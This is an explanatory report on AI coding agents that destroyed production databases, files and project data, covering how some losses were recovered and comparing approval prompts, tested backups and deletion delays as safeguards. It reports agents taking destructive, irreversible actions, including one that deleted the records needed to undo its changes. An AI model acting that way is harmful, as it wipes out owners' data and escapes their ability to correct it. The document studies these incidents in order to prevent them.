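AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. He had to pay for a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested.

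The command worked as designed, but it relied on a record of the wrong things. ofer's cleanup device could fail in the same way if its record of the agent's work were wrong.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. This tests the restoration before anything goes wrong, whereas the owner of an ordinary backup and ofer's agent test it only afterwards.

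### Incomplete recoveries

Replit, Railway and AWS all still had a usable copy. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported a similar case. Claude had deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes at the University of Chicago, but Dropbox still had them.

Other owners were less fortunate. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work.

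An agent can also delete the records needed to undo its changes. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's claim that Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the deleted files included data that could have helped reverse the changes. The story is based on a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, so it is weak evidence.

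Journalists are more likely to report dramatic losses and surprising rescues, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often recovery succeeds. They do show that a backup is of little use if the command that deletes the original data can also delete the backup.

### Approval and delay

Developers' published rules mostly call for a pause before a risky step. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. Railway's own agent presents every destructive operation for review before carrying it out.

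Users often switch such checks off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising the agent, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. Relying on intervention is reasonable for a long programming task, where most mistakes are easy to reverse. It would not have helped PocketOS, where somebody would have had to notice the mistake and react within nine seconds.

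Approval doesn't always help either. Grigorev saw that the agent was proposing to run the Terraform command and let it go ahead, because he had the same mistaken idea of what it would delete. A 48-hour delay would have given him time to notice that the course platform was down and cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab recommends such delays for destructive actions in general, along with access tokens limited to what the task needs. Delays can't protect against every mistake, because waiting two days to send each email would be impractical and some deletions must be immediate for legal or security reasons. But for stored data, a delay has a clear advantage over approval, because people can recognise a mistake after seeing its effects.
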